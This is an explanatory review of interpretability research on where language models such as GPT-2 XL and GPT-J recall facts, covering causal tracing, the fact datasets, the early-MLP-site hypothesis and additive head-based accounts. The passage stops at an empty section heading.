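# Whether findings about where language models recall facts hold across relations, subject areas and models

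## How a model is asked for a fact and how recall is located

A large language model learns many facts from the text on which it trains. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters released in 2021, continues with "Seattle". That fact is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, try to find out where. The best-known answer comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who traced recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to one type of module in the middle layers, as the model processes the end of the subject's name. Their evidence was an average over 1,000 facts of mixed kinds and a few models of similar design. Researchers disagree about whether the answer also holds for other relations, subject areas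 and models.

### Facts, templates and prompts

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The relation is the type of link between the subject and the object, so (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) has the same relation. To ask a model for the object, researchers first write a template for the relation, with slots for the subject and object. They then fill in the subject and leave out the object to make the prompt. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) distinguishes triples, templates and prompts, which is useful because one triple can have hundreds of prompts.

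The usual test of whether a language model "knows" a fact goes back to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. A model knows a triple of subject, relation and object if it predicts the missing object in a sentence that expresses the triple. They worked mostly with models such as BERT, which can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence. GPT-type models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each next piece of text from what comes before it, so the object has to come last and the prompt stops just before it.

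A correct answer is not conclusive evidence that a model knows a fact. Petroni and colleagues pointed out that BERT might answer correctly because it had learned which words tend to occur together, and some test facts contain a surface cue, a feature of the name or wording that gives the answer away. A wrong answer is not conclusive either, since the model might have answered correctly if the prompt had been worded differently. Petroni and colleagues therefore described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

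### What happens between the prompt and the answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-J splits "The Space Needle" into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The final piece, "le", is the last subject token, and much of the dispute is about what the model computes at that position.

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers: 28 in GPT-J, 48 in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes two contributions and adds them on, so the state at any depth is a running sum of everything that earlier layers have added. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at token position $i$ after layer $l$, then

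$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from the attention module, which computes it from the states at position $i$ and at all earlier positions. It is the only part of the network that moves information from one token position to another. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP module (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward module), which works on each position separately. It adds the new attention output to the state from the layer below, rescales the sum to give a vector $x$, and computes

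$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps $x$ onto a set of neurons, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron, and the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. Each layer has its own pair of matrices. GPT-J differs slightly in that it computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so its MLP does not take in the same layer's attention output.

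The model reads its prediction off the final state at the last token of the prompt, which in the example is "of". To affect the prediction, anything it computed about the Space Needle at "le" has to reach "of", and only attention can carry it there. Each position draws only on earlier positions, so the state at "le" cannot depend on the words "is in the city of". When the subject opens the sentence, the model processes the name before it has any sign of which relation the prompt is about. In a prompt such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the relation comes before the name.

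### Causal tracing

Localization means finding which layers, modules and token positions a given output depends on. Examining the model's internal states alone cannot show this, because a state can contain information that the model never uses. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced for facts, alters the computation and measures how the output changes. It adapts causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step.

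The method needs three runs of the model. In the clean run, the researchers leave the prompt unchanged and save every state, along with the probability the model gives to the right object. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leave the rest of the prompt alone. The model still receives "is in the city of" but loses most of the information about which building the sentence describes, so the probability of the right answer drops. In the third run, they corrupt the subject in the same way, but replace the state at one chosen token and layer with its saved clean version, then let the rest of the computation run without further changes. If the right answer comes back, that one state was enough to carry the lost information.

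Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the right object $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for the corrupted run with state $h_i^{(l)}$ restored. The total effect is what the noise takes away:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o].$$

The indirect effect of a state is what restoring it gives back:

$$\mathrm{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o].$$

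Averaging over $N$ facts gives the average total effect and, for each place in the network, the average indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathrm{TE}_k, \qquad \mathrm{AIE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathrm{IE}_k.$$

Because prompts differ in length, researchers average results by token role, such as "last subject token" or "last token of the prompt", rather than by position number.

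Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide the indirect effect by the total effect, which gives the fraction of the lost probability that the restored state brings back:

$$\text{fraction restored} = \frac{P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]}{P[o] - P_*[o]}.$$

A value of 0 means that restoring the state did nothing, and 1 means that it undid the damage completely.

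For the Space Needle prompt, Hase and colleagues report that GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 once noise is added to the subject. The total effect is $0.923 - 0.001 = 0.922$. Suppose that restoring one state brings the probability back to 0.60 (an invented figure). The indirect effect is then $0.60 - 0.001 = 0.599$, and the fraction restored is $0.599 / 0.922 \approx 0.65$. The prompt has nine tokens and GPT-J has 28 layers, so a full map of this fact has 252 cells, each with a value calculated this way.

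An average over facts depends on which of the two measures is used. For a second invented fact, about which the model is less sure, the probability of the correct answer is 0.20 in the clean run, 0.05 with noise and 0.15 after restoration. The fraction restored is 0.67, almost the same as for the Space Needle, but the indirect effect is only 0.10. If the indirect effects of these two facts are averaged, the Space Needle accounts for six-sevenths of the total. Maps built from raw probabilities therefore give more weight to the facts about which the model is most confident.

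The map also depends on several practical choices. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings and repeated each trace with ten different noise samples. On GPT-2 XL, this cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. With much weaker noise, the total effect was so small that they could hardly make out the indirect effects. The prompt can also be damaged in other ways, and the choice of method can affect the result.

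Researchers also have to choose what to restore. The state $h_i^{(l)}$ contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a large effect at layer 15 shows that the information is present by then but is little evidence of which module put it there. To separate the modules, researchers restore only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. When Meng and colleagues did this one layer at a time, they found almost no effect, which suggests that the contributions build up over several layers. They then restored ten neighbouring layers together and plotted the result at the centre, so a value plotted at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL belongs to layers 13 to 22. In GPT-J, a window of the same width covers more than a third of the network. Hase and colleagues mostly used a window of five layers.

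Even a clean trace has limits. Restoring the final state at the last token always recovers the full original probability, because the model computes its answer from that state, so a strong effect near the output is expected. The indirect effects of different states also do not add up to the total effect. A state restored at layer 10 feeds the state at layer 11, so the two measurements largely count the same information twice. Most importantly, the method tests whether a state is sufficient to recover the answer in a damaged run, not whether the model needs that state in a normal run. To test the latter, researchers use knockouts, in which they block a module's output or an attention connection and measure the effect on the model's answer.

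### The fact collections

Nearly all the experiments draw their facts from five collections, and four of the five are related by descent.

The oldest of the four is LAMA, which Petroni and colleagues assembled from existing sources. Its largest part has 34,039 triples from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. These cover 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts per relation. Smaller parts cover people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly", and 305 rewritten quiz questions. Each Wikidata relation has one handwritten template, and every answer is a single token.

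Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, studied whether models give the same answer when the wording changes. They took LAMA's Wikidata relations, dropped three that were badly defined or too mixed, and wrote paraphrases for the other 38. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 templates, between two and twenty per relation. The templates for one television relation include "originally aired on" and "premiered on", with subjects such as *Seinfeld* and *Homeland*.

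CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built from ParaRel, is the dataset that localization studies use most. It has 21,919 records, with an average of 645 per relation, which implies about 34 relations. Each record contains a true triple, a false object, two paraphrases, and prompts about similar subjects. For example, one record gives "Ankara" as the true location of Gazi University's headquarters and "Glasgow" as the false one. The false object is used for model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it states a different object for a given subject and relation. Tracing uses only the true object. CounterFact has 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects, so each object is the answer for about 27 subjects on average.

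*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader set of 47 relations to study how models get from a subject to an object. The set includes factual relations (the instrument a musician plays), common-sense ones (the colour of a banana), linguistic ones (the past tense of a verb) and stereotyped associations (the gender of a doctor). Of the 26 factual relations, 20 come from CounterFact.

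The fifth collection, zsRE, comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which turned relations into ordinary questions, many written by crowd workers, to train systems that extract facts from text. Researchers on model editing later adopted the questions. A typical question is what year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service.

| Collection | Size | Form | Example |
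|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | about 51,000 facts; 41 Wikidata relations plus smaller sets | sentence with a gap, one template for each Wikidata relation | iPod Touch is produced by … (Apple) |
| ParaRel | 26,813 facts in the version its authors tested; 38 relations | sentence with a gap, 2 to 20 templates per relation | *Homeland* premiered on … (Showtime) |
| CounterFact | 21,919 records; about 34 relations | sentence to complete, with paraphrases and a false answer | The headquarters of Gazi University is in … (Ankara) |
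| Hernandez set | about 11,000 examples; 47 relations in four categories | sentence to complete | Miles Davis plays the … (trumpet) |
| zsRE | 10,000 records in the portion Meng and colleagues used | question | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? (1958) |

CounterFact and the factual part of the Hernandez set mostly cover the same relations and take their facts from the same database, so a pattern found in both has less support than it would if the datasets were independent. Finding the pattern in zsRE, or in the common-sense and linguistic relations, is stronger evidence.

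### Keeping only the facts a model gets right

If a model cannot name the city where the Space Needle stands, adding noise cannot disrupt its recall of that fact, and tracing cannot locate it. Researchers therefore run the prompts first and discard the facts that the model gets wrong. This filtering is sensible, but its details vary and it changes the sample of facts being studied.

Studies differ in how they test whether a model knows a fact, so a fact that counts as known in one might well fail the test in another. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each text with its most likely words and kept a fact if the right object appeared before any other capitalized word. Hase and colleagues accepted the right object anywhere in the first 36 tokens of GPT-J's continuation; 32.6% of the facts passed, leaving 652. Hernandez and colleagues placed eight solved examples of the same relation before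 each question, which helps the model considerably, and kept about half of the questions for GPT-J.

Whether a model answers correctly also depends on the wording of the prompt and the examples in it. In tests by Elazar and colleagues, BERT-large picked the right object for 48.1% of facts with LAMA's original template, but it was right with every paraphrase of that template for only 29.5% of facts. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama3-8B, a model from 2024, answered 52% of prompts correctly after four examples from assorted relations and 69% after four examples of the relation being tested.

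The filter also shifts the balance between relations. By Hernandez and colleagues' counts, three relations (the continent of a landmark, the country of a landmark and a person's native language) supply 28% of the factual examples before filtering and 45% of those that GPT-J gets right. The share from the names of people's mothers and fathers falls from 20% to 8%. A model can often guess a continent or a language because there are few to choose from, but it usually can't guess a parent's name. An average over "known" facts therefore gives extra weight to relations with few possible answers.

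Comparing models is also difficult because they know different numbers of facts. GPT-2 XL correctly named the chief executives of about 15 companies out of 298, GPT-J about 90, and LLaMA-13B, a model from 2023, about 156. Filtering separately for each model means comparing them on different facts. Keeping only the facts that all of them get right avoids this but leaves a small and easy sample. For larger models, Meng and colleagues compromised by reusing the prompts from GPT-2 XL and removing those where the larger model would have given a different answer.

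### What it means for a finding to replicate

If someone repeats a tracing experiment with another relation or model and gets a similar map, how much that proves depends on which features of the maps have to match.

The least demanding standard requires only that the effect appear at the same token position in both experiments, such as the last subject token, whatever the layer or module. A stricter standard also requires the same type of module, so an MLP effect in the first experiment must be an MLP effect in the second. A still stricter one requires the same relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Raw layer numbers can't be compared between models of different depths, since layer 18 is in the first half of GPT-2 XL but the second half of GPT-J. The most demanding standard requires the same individual components, either the same neurons or the same attention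 heads (the separate units that make up an attention module).

A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. When Meng and colleagues traced models from GPT-2 Medium, with 334 million parameters, up to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, they again found strong MLP effects at the last subject token, but the layers where the effects peaked differed from model to model. The finding therefore replicated in token position and module type, but less clearly in depth. For editing, Meng and colleagues picked layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, 38% of the way up, as the centre of the MLP effect. The corresponding choice for GPT-J, which Hase and colleagues also attribute to averaged traces, is layer 6, 21% of the way up. Whether these count as the same depth depends on the tolerance allowed, and a method that uses windows of five or ten layers cannot support a very tight one.

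Comparing individual components works best within a single model. Two relations may both depend on MLP modules in the middle layers but use different neurons there, so a comparison of layers and modules alone would miss the difference. Neuron numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so researchers have to match components by function, which requires a theory of what each component does.

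Any of these standards can be applied to single facts or to an average over many facts, and the results may differ. If half of the facts had broad peaks around layer 8 and the other half around layer 14, the average could peak at layer 11 even though no single fact peaks there.

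## The view that all facts are recalled at one shared site

The simplest reading of the averaged maps is that they describe every fact. On this view, a model looks up what it has learned about a subject at one site, whether the answer is a city, an instrument or a native language. Meng and colleagues proposed the mechanism in 2022, and researchers still start from it. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) call it part of a "canonical picture", though they add that later work has refined it.

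### The two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last subject token in layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. (An appendix implies 6.5 points, but that matches the figure for MLP modules and looks like a mistake.) Restoring states in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt also had a strong effect.

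The two regions are called the early site and the late site. The late site was expected, but the early site was a discovery because it lies far below the output and often several words before the answer appears.

The main support for this view came from measuring the effects of MLP and attention modules separately. Restoring ten layers of MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability, with the peak centred on layer 17. Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the late site, where restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the average probability from 8.47% to 16.5%. These results are consistent with MLP modules retrieving the fact and attention carrying it to the end of the prompt.

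Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, to check whether the last subject token stood out only because it was the last to receive noise. The effects shrank somewhat, but the early site stayed at the last subject token.

### Freezing the MLP modules

A strong MLP effect at the early site is still not proof that the facts come from there. The restored outputs might only tell the rest of the network which building the prompt is about, with the city looked up somewhere else. Meng and colleagues therefore ran a severing test. They restored a clean state at layer $l$ of the last subject token, as before, but froze every MLP output at that token at its value from the corrupted run. The MLP modules could then no longer respond to the clean state. The quantity of interest is the difference this makes:

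$$\text{gap}(l) = \mathrm{AIE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) - \mathrm{AIE}_{\text{MLP frozen}}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Suppose the state at layer 5 identifies the Space Needle but contains nothing about Seattle. Restoring it helps only if later MLP modules can use it to retrieve the city, so freezing those modules should remove the effect and produce a large gap between the results with and without freezing. If the state at layer 25 already contains the city, freezing the MLP modules above it should reduce the effect only slightly.

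Freezing the MLP modules removed the effect of states in the lowest layers, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention modules produced no such transition. So MLP modules somewhere in the middle layers add something that the prediction needs. These results are better evidence than the heat maps alone because they point to a change in what the state contains.

The attention half of the test is not very demanding, because the earlier tokens of the name stay noisy when researchers restore one state. Attention at "le" therefore has little clean information to collect from "Space" and "Need", whether or not it is frozen. The result suggests that attention adds little once the last token has a clean state, but it can't rule out that attention helps to combine the name's tokens before that point.

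### The hypothesis and the any-layer conjecture

From these results Meng and colleagues proposed that factual recall is localized in three respects:

- **Module:** the MLP modules do the recalling.
- **Depth:** they do it in a range of middle layers.
- **Token:** they do it while the model processes the last token of the subject.

Each MLP module in the range takes a vector that encodes the subject and outputs a vector that encodes the subject's properties. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt.

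On their project page, Meng and colleagues connect this to the difference between knowing a fact and saying it. Knowledge of a fact should carry over to new wordings, but a memorized sentence need not. They place the knowledge at the early site and the choice of a particular word at the late site, partly because their edits to MLP weights at the early site carried over to paraphrases and their edits to late attention did not.

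The mechanism treats the second matrix of an MLP module as a memory that pairs keys with values. Let $k_s$ be the pattern of neuron activity that the subject $s$ produces, and $v_s$ the vector of its properties. Training is supposed to have set the weights so that

$$W_{\text{out}}\,k_s \approx v_s$$

for a great many subjects at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealized example. One neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single large weight connects it to an output that stands for "in San Francisco". Real models rarely use one neuron per concept, but a matrix can do the same job for directions in a vector space. It can turn the direction for the bridge into a mixture of directions for San Francisco, the year 1937 and the designer Joseph Strauss. The lookup thus returns several facts about the subject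 together.

Meng and colleagues went further and conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact equally well. This is plausible because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and the sum is the same whichever layer contributes a given term. They also drew on experiments by Sumu Zhao and colleagues, who found in 2021 that swapping adjacent transformer layers barely changed a model's behaviour. Those experiments were on BERT, however, and the argument about sums is only approximate, because each MLP module also receives the outputs of the layers below it as input.

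The conjecture that any fact can be stored in any middle layer makes the view more general and harder to refute. Two facts with different peaks within that range would then be no evidence against it.

### The repetition on GPT-J

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the tracing on GPT-J to inform the design of MEMIT, a method that edits thousands of facts at once. They traced 501 facts that GPT-J gets right and found the same broad structure, with MLP effects at the last subject token and attention effects at the end of the prompt.

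Unlike GPT-2 XL, GPT-J also showed a strong attention effect in the first layers at the last subject token. In the earlier work, Meng and colleagues had noticed this effect in both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and offered two explanations. Attention weights might store some of the facts in these models, or a model with fewer layers might have to join up the pieces of a name within a layer or two, which would concentrate the attention effect in those layers.

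The severing test favoured the second explanation. Freezing attention at the last subject token did not change the curve, while freezing the MLP modules produced a large gap that shrank after layer 8. The MLP result is the stronger evidence because, if early attention had already written the answer, a state restored just above it should have kept its effect even with the MLP modules frozen.

Meng and colleagues took layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J as the critical range and described the modules there as each adding part of the memory. These layers are all in the first third of the model, so "middle" describes them only loosely. The MLP peak in GPT-2 XL is slightly deeper, about 35% of the way through the model.

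*Circuit-Diff* (2026) later found the early MLP site in Gemma-2-2B, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found it in language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Qwen-based models are a partial exception. Early attention contributes more than the MLP modules in these models, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025).

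### Three steps from the subject to the answer

Tracing does not show how the model gets from a store of properties to the one the prompt asks for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using knockouts in undamaged runs. They used CounterFact prompts that the models answer correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J) and arrived at a three-step account.

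In the first step, MLP modules enrich the subject's state. To see what the state at the last subject token contained, Geva and colleagues treated it as the model's final state and took the 50 vocabulary items that would score highest. Leaving out common words, they measured the share of these items that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which they called the attributes rate. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the list at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL includes "Jr", "Sr" and "era", but by layer 35 it includes "NHL", "Rangers" and "Canucks". The average rate rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, far above the rate at other token positions.

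The name alone could not account for this. In GPT-2 XL, the best single token embedding in a subject's name had an average attributes rate of 19.3%. Geva and colleagues then blocked ten consecutive layers of one module type at the last subject token and measured the rate at layer 40. Blocking early MLP modules lowered the rate by about 88%, while blocking attention lowered it by less than 30%.

In the second step, information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. Geva and colleagues used the knockout to stop this token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, across nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%, but at higher layers, so information about the relation seems to arrive first. When the last token could attend to only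 one of the subject's tokens, the prediction usually stayed the same if that was the subject's final token. Otherwise, its probability fell by 50 to 100%.

Some of the 60% drop is unrelated to factual recall. GPT models depend heavily on the first token in the prompt, and the subject often comes first. When the first token was left unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was about 40%, and the two stages were still clearly visible.

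In the third step, attention extracts the answer. Geva and colleagues examined what each attention module added to the last token. They counted an extraction whenever this addition raised the score of the model's eventual answer more than that of any other word. This happened in at least one layer for about seven in ten prompts.

| Measurement by Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
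| Prompts with an extraction by attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The same, with attention to the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| The same, with attention to all other tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Prompts with an extraction by an MLP module at the last token | 31.3% | 41% |
| Attention extractions in which a head's own weights link subject and answer | 30.2% | 39.3% |

These results partly support the view that all facts are recalled at one shared site, because knockouts and causal tracing measure different things but both point to MLP modules at the last subject token.

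Geva and colleagues' results also support a looser version of the hypothesis. They gave the lower MLP layers a larger role than Meng and colleagues did, and concluded that attention weights store some associations too. At the point of extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's state favoured, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000. The state clearly contains information about the subject, but attention still has to single out the answer from many candidates, and in roughly a third of extractions a head's own weights contain the link between the two. The attributes rate is also an imperfect measure, because reading an intermediate state as vocabulary is only an approximation and works worst in the early layers.

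### What the view implies for an untested relation

The order of the words in a prompt explains why neither group needed a separate mechanism for each relation. "Tower Bridge crosses the" and "Tower Bridge opened in the year" begin with the same two words. Later words cannot affect the states at "Bridge", so these are identical in the two prompts. If the lookup happens there, it has to return the river, the year and any other fact the rest of the prompt might require. The relation only affects which of these facts attention later selects.

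If this view is correct, tracing any new relation should show a strong MLP effect at the last subject token, in the same range of layers as for the model's other relations, and a weak attention effect above the first few layers. Freezing the MLP modules at that site should remove the effect of the states below them, and blocking them in an undamaged run should make the model lose the answer. The words that express the relation should matter mainly for extraction.

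A relation would count against the view if the model could still recall the answers with the MLP modules at the subject disabled, or if the decisive lookup happened at the relation's words or at the last token. A different peak layer within the usual range would not count against it, because the any-layer conjecture allows for that. A different set of neurons would not either, because the hypothesis is about modules and layers.

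The direction of the question should matter, however. If the model were asked which bridge crosses the Thames at a certain point, it would start from "Thames" and need a different key. Meng and colleagues found that their edits were directional in this way, since changing the city a model gave for the Space Needle did not change the reverse statement.

The same reasoning extends to common-sense facts, such as the colour of a banana, if the answer is a stored property of a named subject. It is a much weaker guide when the model has to work out the answer, such as which of two cities is further north. The view that all facts are recalled at one site goes beyond what Meng and colleagues tested. They said that they had not investigated logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and in their MEMIT work they added temporal reasoning, linguistic and procedural knowledge, and symmetric relations to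 that list.

### What the averages cannot show

None of the three studies breaks its localization results down by relation, even in the appendices. Meng and colleagues' first study shows example traces for people, a company and a brand. Their second compares 27 relations, but only for how well editing works. Geva and colleagues split their prompts by whether the subject opens the sentence. Information from the subject moved to the last token in the same layers either way, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on word order but doesn't show whether it holds for individual relations.

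The overall averages can't show how much the effect varies between relations or facts. CounterFact has about 34 relations, so an even sample of 1,000 facts would contain about 29 from each. If one relation had no MLP effect at the early site, the other 33 would need to average only 6.8 points to give the reported 6.6. The averages could also hide larger differences. The MLP peak is about 35% of the probability lost to noise, which could mean that every fact recovers roughly a third of its loss, or that a third of the facts recover all of it and the rest none. The confidence intervals around the peak are narrow, but they measure the precision of the mean rather than how much the facts differ.

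Results in Meng and colleagues' own appendix suggest that the site of recall differs considerably between facts. When they picked the best run of ten MLP layers separately for each fact, at any token, the probability of the answer rose to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% at the best single location for all facts. Part of this difference arises because the highest of several hundred noisy values is bound to be high, and some of the best runs may lie outside the subject's tokens. Still, the average rise in probability at the shared location was less than half the rise at the individual ones.

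Some exceptions are visible in single traces. For NTFS, a file system developed by Microsoft, the decisive MLP effect is at the last letter of the name, as the view requires. For Windows Media Player, another Microsoft product, it is at "Windows". The relation is the same, so the difference must come from the names. For Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive word is "Mitsubishi". For Madame de Montesson, in a prompt about her place of death, it is "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her.

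Even for a single fact, causal tracing can give different layers when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed recall of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for a prompt beginning "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and at layer 20 for one beginning "The Eiffel Tower remains". The prompts are identical up to "Tower", so the model's undamaged states at that word must be the same in both. The four-layer difference must therefore come from how the model processes those states at later tokens or from measurement noise, not from a difference in where the fact is stored.

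## The view that several mechanisms share the work in varying proportions

On this view, recall has no single site. Several components contribute to it, and the size of each contribution can differ from one relation to the next. When a prompt asks which country a building is in, some components respond to the words "in the country of" by making every country more likely, whichever building is named, while others favour anything connected with the building. The rival view is that the MLP modules at the subject's last token do all the recalling, and the rest of the network only selects the answer and carries it to the end of the prompt.

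Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) made the main case for this view in *Summing Up The Facts*. They call recall additive when several components each directly raise the right answer's score, the components differ in which other answers they favour, and together they put the right answer first, even if some would not do so alone.

Their toy example is a model that has to tell whether a number is divisible by six. It could memorize the multiples of six, or it could give one point to even numbers and one to multiples of three, and answer yes whenever the total is above 1.5. Six gets two points, while four and nine get one each, so adding the two rules together solves a task that neither can solve alone.

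### Splitting a prediction into contributions

Before a language model calculates probabilities, it gives each word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The final state at the last token is a sum of everything the modules have added there, and apart from a rescaling step the logits depend on it linearly. Each component therefore has its own share in every logit, which researchers calculate by direct logit attribution (DLA). If a component adds the vector $c$ at the last token, $u_w$ is the vector the model uses to score the word $w$, and $s$ is the rescaling factor, then

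$$\mathrm{DLA}(c,w)=\frac{u_w\cdot c}{s}.$$

An attention head reads from many tokens, so one figure per head can't show whether the evidence came from the subject or from the relation's words. Chughtai and colleagues therefore split the figure by source token. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, and the part that comes from token $j$ is

$$\mathrm{DLA}_j(w)=\frac{u_w\cdot(\alpha_j W x_j)}{s},$$

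where $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention to the token, $x_j$ is the normalized state there, and $W$ is the head's own weight matrix. Adding these parts over "The Colosseum" gives the head's subject contribution. Adding them over "is in the country of" gives its relation contribution.

They applied this to Pythia-2.8B, a model from 2023, using about 100 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. Most of the answers were countries, cities, sports and other words from fairly small sets.

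### Four kinds of component

Chughtai and colleagues classify the heads separately for each relation, by their average contributions to the right answer. A head is a subject head if the subject contributes more than ten times as much as the relation's words, a relation head if the reverse is true, and mixed otherwise. For example, a head with invented averages of 0.50 from the subject and 0.04 from the relation has a ratio of 12.5, so it is a subject head. If the relation contributed 0.06 instead, the ratio would be 8.3 and the head would be mixed. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues say.

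Subject heads extract properties of the subject even if the prompt asks for something else. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still adds "basketball". Relation heads add many possible answers to the question, in much the same proportions for every subject. Mixed heads do both. To check that the relation heads' output barely depends on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the five strongest relation heads from a prompt about one athlete and inserted them into a prompt about another. On average, the model did no worse at naming the sport.

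The MLP modules at the last token are the fourth kind of component. They raise the scores of a wide range of possible answers without favouring the right one. They are separate from the MLP computations at the early site, which take place at the subject.

### The Colosseum's country

For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject heads for countries promote "Italy", "Rome", "Roman" and "Italian", and a subject head for sports promotes "fight". These heads would promote the same words if the prompt were about a different fact about the Colosseum.

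The relation heads and MLP modules favour countries. Chughtai and colleagues list the outputs for the Eiffel Tower, but these vary little with the subject. The strongest relation head favours words such as "territory", "countries", "England", "France", "Germany" and "Italy". The MLP modules put "Niger" first, then the beginning of "Burkina Faso". Italy is a country and is connected with the Colosseum, so it gets support from both the subject side and the relation side. Rome gets strong support only from the subject side, and France only from the relation side.

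Two mixed heads show the same process in numbers. L23H22 means head 22 in layer 23.

| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| L23H22, from the subject | 0.960 | 0.722 |
| L23H22, from the relation's words | 0.304 | 0.220 |
| L26H8, from the subject | 0.963 | 1.110 |
| L26H8, from the relation's words | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| Both heads, all tokens | 2.329 | 2.144 |

L26H8 alone would make "Rome" the top answer. Adding L23H22 puts Italy ahead. (The totals differ slightly from the sums of the parts, probably because the heads also attend to other tokens, such as "Fact".) In the model's final ranking, Italy comes first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania has no obvious connection with the Colosseum, so its high rank suggests that some components promote countries regardless of the subject.

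Attribution by source token shows which words a head reads from, but information read from the relation's words may have originated in the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped all but the last of the relation's words from attending to "The Colosseum", Italy fell from first to sixteenth among the words that L23H22 drew from the relation. For the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal, the right country stayed first. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one relation head gave "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, but it stopped doing so when they blocked the same path.

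### Heads that serve several relations

Some heads contribute to more than one relation. L13H31 is an important relation head for both sports and countries. Chughtai and colleagues found that the words it promotes most across 10,000 CounterFact prompts are mainly words for places and positions. They guess that it helps with sports because a word such as "basketball" can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium". L18H25, a mixed head, also contributes to both relations, although it seems to specialize in transport and consumer goods. It may contribute to sports because "Golf" is also the name of a car.

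Other heads are narrower. L17H2 extracts a country along with its cities and currency, and attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or city. L22H17 is used for the sport relation, but the only sport it extracts is basketball. So heads seem to specialize in categories of words that only partly match relations. People chose these categories by reading lists of words, so the labels are best treated as rough.

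### How much each component contributes

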